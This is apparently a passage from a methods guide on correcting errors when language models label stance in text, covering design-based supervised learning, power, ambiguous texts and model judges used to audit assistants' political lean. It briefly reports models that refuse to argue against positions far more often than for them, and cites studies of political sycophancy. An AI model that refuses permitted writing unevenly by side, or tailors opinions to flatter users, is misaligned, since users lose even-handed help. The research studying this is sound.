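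This correction assumes that the model's error rates are the same in the collection as in the hand-labelled sample. But the false-positive rate for favour depends on the mix of texts that aren't in favour. Suppose a model labels 2 per cent of off-topic posts and 20 per cent of news reports as favour. If the two kinds are equally common, the rate is 11 per cent. If a council vote adds many news reports, the rate rises towards 20 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. Error rates from a benchmark such as VAST are therefore of little use for correcting a count of search results, because nearly all the benchmark's neutral texts are unrelated to the target.

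Small errors in the estimated rates also change the corrected share. In the example with an observed share of 0.40, a false-positive rate of 0.10 instead of 0.05 lowers the corrected share from 0.64 to 0.60, and a rate of 0.15 lowers it to 0.56. The effect is larger when h and f are close, because the correction multiplies any error in the observed share by 1 / (h − f). For Mistral on the hate-speech tweets, where h was 0.949 and f was 0.604, the factor is 2.9. The formula can return a negative share when the observed share is lower than the estimated false-positive rate.

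Using the same hit rate and false-positive rate to correct groups whose error rates differ can make a comparison between them worse. In the example of younger and older residents, the pooled hit rate is 0.70 and the pooled false-positive rate is 0.075. Correcting with these rates turns the measured 38 and 27 per cent into 49 and 31 per cent, so the false gap grows from 11 points to 18. Using each group's own rates gives the correct 40 per cent for both.

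*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, in a study of online conversations that models had labelled for toxicity. The labels made conversations appear to escalate after comments that address another person as "you". The problem went undetected because the labels agreed well with human labels, and correcting for validated error rates did not fix it. The paper notes that the damage depends on where in the conversation the errors fall, which a single overall error rate does not show. It recommends hand-labelling a sample that covers the parts of the conversation being compared, and basing the final estimate on human labels.

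### Adding a random hand-coded sample

Instead of estimating error rates, a researcher can measure the average error directly. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. The model labels all N texts, and people label a random sample of n of them. Writing 1 for a favour label and 0 for any other, the estimated share is

average model label over all N texts + average of (human label − model label) over the n sampled texts.

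Suppose the model labels 44 per cent of 10,000 posts as favour, and people label a random 500 of them. In that sample, people find 150 favourable posts (30 per cent) and the model finds 210 (42 per cent). The model's share is 12 points too high on the sample, so the corrected share for all the posts is 44 − 12, or 32 per cent.

The method does not depend on why the model errs or whether its errors cancel. The sample must be random, because picking texts for their high risk scores would make the correction too large.

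Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami, Brandon Stewart and others developed for social scientists, extends the idea to regressions. It replaces each label with a corrected value:

corrected value = model label + (S / π) × (human label − model label).

Here S is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text would be chosen for hand labelling. The corrected value for an unchecked text is the model's label. In the example, π is 500 / 10,000, or 0.05, so 1/π is 20. If the model labelled a checked post favour and the person disagreed, its corrected value is 1 + 20 × (0 − 1), or −19. This is a strange value for one post, but each checked post represents 20 posts, and the average over all 10,000 is again 32 per cent. The researcher then uses the corrected values as the outcome in an ordinary regression. If the model errs more often in one group,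 the sample will contain more errors from that group, and the coefficient takes them into account. The full method first trains a statistical model on the hand labels to improve the language model's labels.

The probability π can vary between texts as long as the researcher knows it and it is never zero. This allows a compromise with the selective review described in the last section. For example, people could label 20 per cent of the posts with high risk scores and 2 per cent of the others. Each error found in the second group would then count ten times as much as one found in the first. If people reviewed only the high-risk posts, π would be zero for the rest, and no formula could correct for the errors there.

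Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, set out the same principle for economists, that an estimate built on model labels is valid only if the researcher combines them with a hand-labelled validation sample. Fang and colleagues list software packages for this, grouped by whether they correct errors in the outcome of a regression, in its predictors or in both. A study that uses stance to predict something else needs a package that corrects errors in predictors.

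All these methods move the estimate towards the human labels, so any mistakes the coders share carry over into the result. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem.

### The price in statistical power

After the correction, the precision of the estimate depends mostly on the hand-coded sample, because that is where the information about the model's errors comes from. When N is much larger than n, the variance of the estimated share is roughly

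(variance of model labels) / N + (variance of human label − model label) / n.

The table applies this to 10,000 posts, of which people label 500. The 80 per cent model, from the example above, wrongly labels 80 of the 500 posts as favour and misses 20 favourable ones. The 95 per cent model wrongly labels 20 and misses 5. The last column shows how many posts people would have to label to get the same precision without a model.

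| Labels used | Standard error, in points | Equivalent hand-labelled posts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels only | 2.1 | 500 |
| Plus a model with 80 per cent accuracy | 2.0 | about 530 |
| Plus a model with 95 per cent accuracy | 1.1 | about 1,700 |

Ten thousand labels from the weaker model are thus worth about 30 extra hand-labelled posts, while labels from the accurate model more than triple the value of the hand-labelled sample. A small improvement in a strong model can therefore save more hand coding than a large improvement in a weak one.

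A poor model can even make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. With Zephyr's error rates on hate speech, combining 500 human labels with any number of Zephyr's would give an estimate about as precise as 450 human labels alone. Newer versions of the method avoid this by multiplying the model's labels by a factor λ in both parts of the formula. A λ of 0 ignores the model, and a λ of 1 gives the formula above. The software sets λ to the value that gives the lowest variance. For Zephyr this is about 0.45, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 620 human labels.

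Comparisons between groups are less precise, because each group has only part of the sample. Suppose the 10,000 posts come equally from younger and older residents, with 250 hand-labelled posts from each. With the 80 per cent model, the standard error of the corrected difference is about 4 points. If the true difference in support is 5 points, the estimated difference will be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. The uncorrected labels would give a standard error of 1 point, but the estimated difference may be biased.

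The 37-task study shows this trade-off. Without a correction, the models' labels gave false differences in 30 to 38 per cent of cases where the human labels showed none. A correction that tunes λ reduced this rate to the intended 5 per cent with as few as 100 human labels, but it also missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels led to the fewest wrong conclusions, with a risk of about 20 per cent.

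*Language Model Hacking* calls it surprising that the corrections did no better than human labels alone, because in theory they should. It also cites another large study, by Eddie Yang and colleagues, which found that design-based supervised learning usually needs 800 to 1,000 human labels before it helps. Low model accuracy may partly explain why the corrections did no better. Many of the models were wrong on at least a fifth of the texts, and the arithmetic above shows that correction gains very little at that accuracy.

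The good result for 1,000 human labels may not carry over to larger collections. Many of the 21 datasets were small, and the team defined the right conclusion as the one supported by all the human labels in a dataset. For the climate passages, 1,000 labels are more than half of the full set. A researcher who labelled 1,000 of 2.7 million Reddit comments could easily miss differences that exist in the whole collection.

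An ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee if researchers decide when to stop labelling by looking at the results, for example by continuing until the interval is narrow enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. They combine model labels for all texts with human labels that arrive one after another.

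### Leaving ambiguous texts undecided

The corrections assume that every text has one right label, which is not true of a pun or a reply to a comment the annotator can't see. Nakamura and colleagues found that models and people struggle with the same texts, and they propose reporting a range instead. The low end is the result when every ambiguous text is counted as a no, and the high end is the result when every one is counted as a yes.

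Suppose 800 of 1,000 posts are clear, 480 of those are in favour, and the other 200 are ambiguous. The share in favour is then between 480 / 1,000 = 0.48 and (480 + 200) / 1,000 = 0.68. The width of this range always equals the share of ambiguous texts. If half the collection is ambiguous, the range is almost uninformative, which Nakamura and colleagues regard as a reason to revisit the codebook.

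The range can be narrower for stance, because coders can often rule out one of the labels. If 120 of the 200 ambiguous posts might be in favour and the other 80 are either neutral or against, the share in favour lies between 0.48 and 0.60. "Exactly what Dana said last night" widens the ranges for both favour and against, but a grumble that might be a joke widens only the range for against. A researcher would need to record which labels are defensible for each ambiguous text, not just that it is ambiguous.

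Researchers can rarely read a whole collection to find the ambiguous texts. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between several models as a first guess and correct it with a random sample read by a researcher, just as design-based supervised learning corrects labels. Suppose the models disagree on 1,500 of 10,000 posts, and a researcher reads a random 500. In this sample, 40 posts are ambiguous although the models agreed on them, and 15 are clear although the models disagreed. Each sampled post stands for 20, so the estimated number of ambiguous posts is 1,500 + 20 × (40 − 15), or 2,000. The random sample is essential because models often agree on a text that people interpret differently.

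Marking too many texts as ambiguous is safer than marking too few, because extra ones only widen the range, while missed ones can make it too narrow to include the true value. The basic formula also treats the labels on clear texts as correct, although Nakamura and colleagues relax this assumption in their appendix.

A researcher can avoid that assumption by running the random-sample correction twice. In the example where the corrected share was 32 per cent, suppose 20 of the 150 posts that people labelled favour were ambiguous, and so were 30 of the other posts. Counting all 50 as "not favour" leaves 130 favourable posts in the sample, or 26 per cent, and the corrected share becomes 44 + 26 − 42, or 28 per cent. Counting all 50 as favour gives 36 per cent in the sample and a corrected share of 38 per cent. The range of 28 to 38 per cent accounts for the model's errors and the ambiguous posts.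 Each end still needs its own margin for sampling error, because the range is not a confidence interval.

### What a study should report

Readers can judge a percentage based on model labels only if they can see how the researcher got from the texts to the number. Useful items to publish are:

- the exact model version, the full prompt and every other combination of model and prompt that the researcher tried, with its result;
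- how the researcher chose the hand-labelled texts, how many there were, and each coder's labels;
- a table of model labels against human labels, with a separate one for each group that the study compares;
- the share of each label before and after correction, with a confidence interval for the corrected figure;
- how many texts were off-topic, neutral, ambiguous or refused, and how the study counted them.

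A researcher who tries many combinations of prompt and model can easily find one that gives a significant result. Fixing the hypothesis, prompt and model in a public plan before the analysis removes much of that freedom. A stricter version is to develop the prompt on current models, name in the plan which future models would qualify, and run the final analysis on the first of them to come out, so that the prompt can't have been tuned to the model used.

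We could report the main result of the invented Main Street study in four sentences: "The model labelled 44 per cent of 10,000 posts as supporting the ban. Two people labelled a random 500 of the 10,000, and after we correct for the model's errors, support is 32 per cent (95 per cent interval 28 to 36). Fifty of the 500 posts could be read either way, and depending on how we count them, support is between 28 and 38 per cent. With four paraphrases of the prompt, the corrected figure ranged from 31 to 34 per cent."

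## Using language models to label the opinions of other models

Researchers also use language models to label text that other models wrote. To find out whether an AI assistant favours one side of an issue, they ask it to write many texts on the issue and have a second model, often called a judge, label the stance of each one. The labelling works as it does for tweets, but here researchers use the labels to evaluate the assistant, so labelling errors can make it look politically biased.

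Many earlier studies gave models questionnaires with fixed options. These need no labeller, but they look little like what people type into a chatbot. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. They gave a reduced set of the combined requests to eight models and collected 25.4 million answers, too many for people to read.

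In some ways these answers are easier to label than tweets, because they are longer, usually name the target and are rarely off-topic. Two members of the IssueBench team labelled 500 answers and disagreed on only 14. But many answers don't take a clear side. Of the 500, 93 were neutral or ambivalent, 119 mostly supported one side while mentioning the other, and 60 were refusals. The labeller often has to decide whether an answer with three arguments for and two against is balanced or slightly in favour.

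### How a labeller's lean becomes a model's lean

Suppose two assistants each write 100 texts about a proposal to ban cars from Main Street. Assistant A is balanced, and assistant B tends to favour the ban. One labeller labels half of the balanced texts as slightly supportive. Another labels 60 per cent of the texts that take a side as neutral because they also mention counter-arguments.

| | Favour | Neutral | Against | Favour minus against |
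|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, correct labels | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Assistant A, first labeller | 50 | 30 | 20 | +30 |
| Assistant B, correct labels | 50 | 40 | 10 | +40 |
| Assistant B, second labeller | 20 | 76 | 4 | +16 |

Röttger and colleagues say that a model has a clear tendency on an issue when at least half of its answers take the same stance. By that rule, the first labeller's labels make the balanced assistant look like a supporter of the ban, and the second's make the partisan assistant look neutral. If one team tested the balanced assistant with the first labeller and another tested the partisan assistant with the second, readers would conclude that the balanced assistant was the more partisan.

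Using the same labeller for both assistants would not remove the error. The first labeller adds 30 points to A's lean but only 20 to B's, because A wrote a larger number of balanced texts that could be mislabelled.

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, had four models label the same 3,822 answers to questions such as which of two workers lacked stamina. Each model chose the person the answer pointed to, or neither. According to labels from another model, half the answers pointed to neither person and a quarter to each. GPT-5.4 came close to this split, but Llama 3.1 8B chose the second person for 29.7 per cent of answers and the first for 15.1 per cent. Gemma 4 12B leaned slightly towards the first. These questions measure stereotypes, not politics, but a researcher who used only Llama would report a 15-point lean towards the second person that comes mostly from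 Llama's labelling.

### The IssueBench labeller and its successors

IssueBench uses a five-point scale ("only pro", "mostly pro", neutral, "mostly con" and "only con") and a separate label for refusals. Röttger and colleagues tested 13 models with eight prompts on the 500 hand-labelled answers. The best combination, Llama 3.1 70B with a long prompt defining every label, had a macro-F1 of 0.77. The same model scored 0.62 with its worst prompt, and Mistral 7B's scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.71.

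In most of its errors, Llama confused "only" with "mostly", and it almost never confused pro with con. Merging the "only" and "mostly" labels on each side raised the score to 0.88. This score applies to the finding that the models' answers were closer to the views of Democratic voters than to those of Republicans on 17 of 20 issues, because that comparison uses the merged labels. The lower score applies to the finding that models often hedge, which depends on the distinction between "only" and "mostly". For example, GPT-4o mini mostly gave hedged support on 77 of the 212 issues when told to write positively about them.

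The score of 0.77 is probably slightly too high for new texts, because Röttger and colleagues chose the best of 104 combinations on the same 500 answers they used to calculate it. Llama 3.1 70B was also one of the eight models under test. The prompt printed in the paper mistakenly describes a text that is mostly against the issue as a core example of "2", the label for mostly pro. The error seems to have done little harm, since Llama rarely confused the two sides, but such an error could shift labels in one direction.

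*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used the same six labels to audit six models before the Swedish election of September 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 148,302 answers. The team planned to have two people check 540 of them but had not finished when the paper came out. In the results, ChatGPT gives neutral or ambivalent text more often than the other models, but this depends on what Gemini counts as neutral.

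IssueBench defines "mostly" as about 90 per cent of the text, so an answer that gives 80 per cent of its space to one side could be labelled neutral. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, lowered the threshold to 75 per cent. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (2026) points out that a broadly worded prompt leaves such thresholds to the judge.

Because a model's own politics may affect the labels it gives, Chalkidis took the majority label of three models from Chinese, European and American developers. Agreement among the three (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.91 on answers to template requests like IssueBench's and 0.82 on answers to more natural requests, which drew more hedged text. Alpha measures only agreement, and the models can make the same mistakes.

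The wording of a request can also make a model's answer lean to one side before any labelling. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 2 is entirely on one side, GPT-5.4 mini's answers to supposedly neutral template questions about climate change averaged 1.63 towards urgent action, compared with 0.39 for natural questions. Chalkidis attributes the gap to the template's mention of "the appropriate policy response", which seemed to imply that the problem was severe.

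### A seven-step scale checked by one person

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, tested whether AI agents lose their variety of opinion when they talk to each other. In each run, 25 agents driven by the same small model discussed a topic such as abortion for ten rounds. Another model, Gemma 2 9B, labelled each message on a seven-point scale from "strongly against" to "strongly for". It saw the message and the topic but not the opinion assigned to the agent that wrote it, and it had to quote the phrase that showed the agent's position before giving a label.

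One author labelled 1,473 messages for comparison. Gemma gave the same label for 61.8 per cent of them and was within one step for 92.5 per cent. The weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.777. In 391 of the 562 disagreements, Gemma's label was more extreme than the author's, typically by one step.

Exaggerated labels on both sides mostly cancel in an average. Gemma's mean error was close to zero except on abortion and on messages written by Qwen, where it leaned towards "against" by 0.11 and 0.13 respectively on a scale from −1 to 1. But exaggeration doesn't cancel in a measure of how extreme a group is, and the study found that groups ended further from neutral than the same agents working alone (0.78 compared with 0.60). If every disagreement were one step, Gemma's errors would raise the measured distance from neutral by roughly 0.05, which is too little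 to explain the gap unless Gemma exaggerated much more on messages from groups.

Fadel and colleagues also repeated the analysis with the agents' own declared stances. The main result held. Groups lost more variety than solo agents in 98 of 108 runs under both sets of labels. A difference between two network layouts was statistically significant with Gemma's labels but not with the agents' own.

### A "not applicable" option beside neutral

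In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral texts on 14 topics in 16 languages. They then used a simple classifier to place each neutral text on a scale between the same model's supporting and opposing texts.

Three people checked this by rating neutral texts in four languages from −2 to +2. They used 0 for texts that were neutral, mixed or reasonably balanced, and "NA" for texts too unclear or unrelated to judge. Amayuelas and colleagues excluded the NA texts so that they would not inflate the number of neutral ratings. The Russian rater used NA for 6 of 98 texts, and the other raters did not use it on these topics. An NA option probably matters more for tweets, which often lack context.

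Deciding how far a text leaned was harder. The two English raters gave the same rating to 62.1 per cent of texts, and the rank correlation between them was 0.64. The classifier's correlation with each rater was only 0.31 to 0.37. It was 0.51 to 0.77 for topic averages, and the paper bases its conclusions on averages.

In a separate test, a language model read pairs of texts, one arguing for a position and one against, and judged whether the model that wrote them had helped one side more. Three candidate judges rated between 2.8 and 14.1 per cent of the same pairs as uneven. They agreed on which topics had the most uneven pairs and which side got more help. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that no human raters validated the judge they chose.

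### Why three ways of asking gave different stances

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. To find models' stances on each post, they had the models answer five multiple-choice questions, write a reply to the politician, and write a comment to accompany a shared copy of the post. Gemma 3 27B labelled the replies and comments as support, oppose, neutral or not sure.

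One comparison covered 1,460 cases in which at least four of Gemma 3 12B's five multiple-choice answers agreed. All three methods gave the same stance in 714 of these (49 per cent). Two annotators examined 30 cases in which the methods disagreed. They found three wrong labels from the judge and 22 answers whose stance was weak or qualified. Ten answers missed the post's main point, nine cited a lack of information, and five were refusals. One reply expressed understanding for a post urging Spain to break its alliances with the United States, but said that breaking them was "not necessarily the answer", so it could reasonably be labelled either "oppose" or "neutral".

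Osman and colleagues conclude that the judge's errors explain few of the disagreements, but the evidence is thin. In an earlier check on 35 posts, the judge mislabelled 4 replies and 7 comments, or 11 of 70 labels. In the 30 cases chosen because the methods disagreed, it got only 3 of 60 labels wrong, although one would expect more errors there. The annotators may have been stricter in the first check, or the difference may be chance. The judge labelled 28 of 35 comments correctly in the first check, so its true accuracy on comments could be anywhere from about 64 to 90 per cent.

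The prompts for replies and comments instructed the models to express "a clear opinion", so the models had to take a side when writing. A labeller can't recover a neutral position that was never written. The team also dropped cases in which the methods conflicted, and few neutral stances remained. Support and opposition therefore dominate the results partly because of the study's design.

### Refusals as evidence of a lean

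A model's refusals can also show which way it leans. Amayuelas and colleagues confirmed 790 refusals by hand and found that the models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one. Most of this came from three of the 11 models. Averages that leave out refusals, as Chalkidis's do, would not show such a pattern.

For some prompts, *Framing the Narrative* resubmits a request up to five times if the model refuses or gives an unreadable answer, and excludes requests that still fail. The analysed answers therefore include some that the model first declined to give, though the paper reports refusal rates from the first attempt. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares answers to the same question about two countries and counts it as unequal treatment if the model refuses to answer for only one.

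Refusals are easier to label than hedged opinions. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a model judge labelled whether each of 100 answers complied, and it matched the agreed human labels on 95 of them, with a kappa of 0.857.

### Missing checks

Two audits measured the correlation between their model judges' scores and human scores. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used 700 labels from one coder, and *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used 100 answers rated by three people. The table lists both with the other human checks.

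| Source | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | 500 answers, two authors | macro-F1 0.77, or 0.88 with merged labels |
| Fadel and colleagues | 1,473 messages, one author | same label for 62% |
| Amayuelas and colleagues, classifier | up to 98 texts per rating form, three raters | rank correlation 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Osman and colleagues | 35 posts, two texts each | 89% and 80% of labels right |
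| *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* | 700 labels, one coder | correlation 0.74 |
| *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* | 100 answers, three raters | correlation 0.63 |

Correlation can't detect a constant bias, so a judge that scored every answer one step more favourably than people did could still correlate almost perfectly with them. This matters less for the two audits that used correlation, because they measure how answers change with what the user reveals, and a constant shift cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. A constant bias would matter a great deal for a claim that a model is left-wing or neutral.

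For a claim about which side an assistant favours, the most useful figure is how many balanced answers the judge labelled as for and how many as against. Röttger and colleagues and Osman and colleagues don't report it. Fadel and colleagues give the direction of Gemma's errors but don't separate the neutral messages. They also show that errors depend on which model wrote the text, with a kappa of 0.826 on Mistral's messages and 0.652 on Qwen's. An audit that ranks assistants therefore needs hand-labelled answers from each of them.

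Annotators checked Osman and colleagues' judge by marking its labels right or wrong instead of labelling the texts blind, so the accuracy figures may be too high.

*When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) evaluated a labeller without human labels. Models had to assess political statements charitably, and Mistral Large judged from each text whether the model that wrote it had kept to this role. This design cannot distinguish a labelling error from a lapse by the writing model. Mistral Large kept to the role in 67 per cent of texts and Claude Sonnet in 39 per cent, but Mistral Large was also the judge.

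*Poli-Bias* has a fuller set of checks. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, came from a developer whose models were not being tested. A second judge from another model family rescored every pair of answers, another run hid the country names, and two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Both judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the names made little difference.

Researchers could also test a judge model for bias directly by reversing the target. The judge should label a balanced text about banning cars from Main Street neutral on both "ban cars" and "keep cars". If it finds slight support for both, it is biased towards whichever side the prompt names.

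Röttger, Fadel, Osman and their colleagues all computed their results from uncorrected labels. Hand-labelling a random sample of the answers would allow the corrections described in the previous section. The 500 IssueBench labels don't quite serve this purpose, because the labelled answers came from a pilot study, not from the 25.4 million answers that the results describe.
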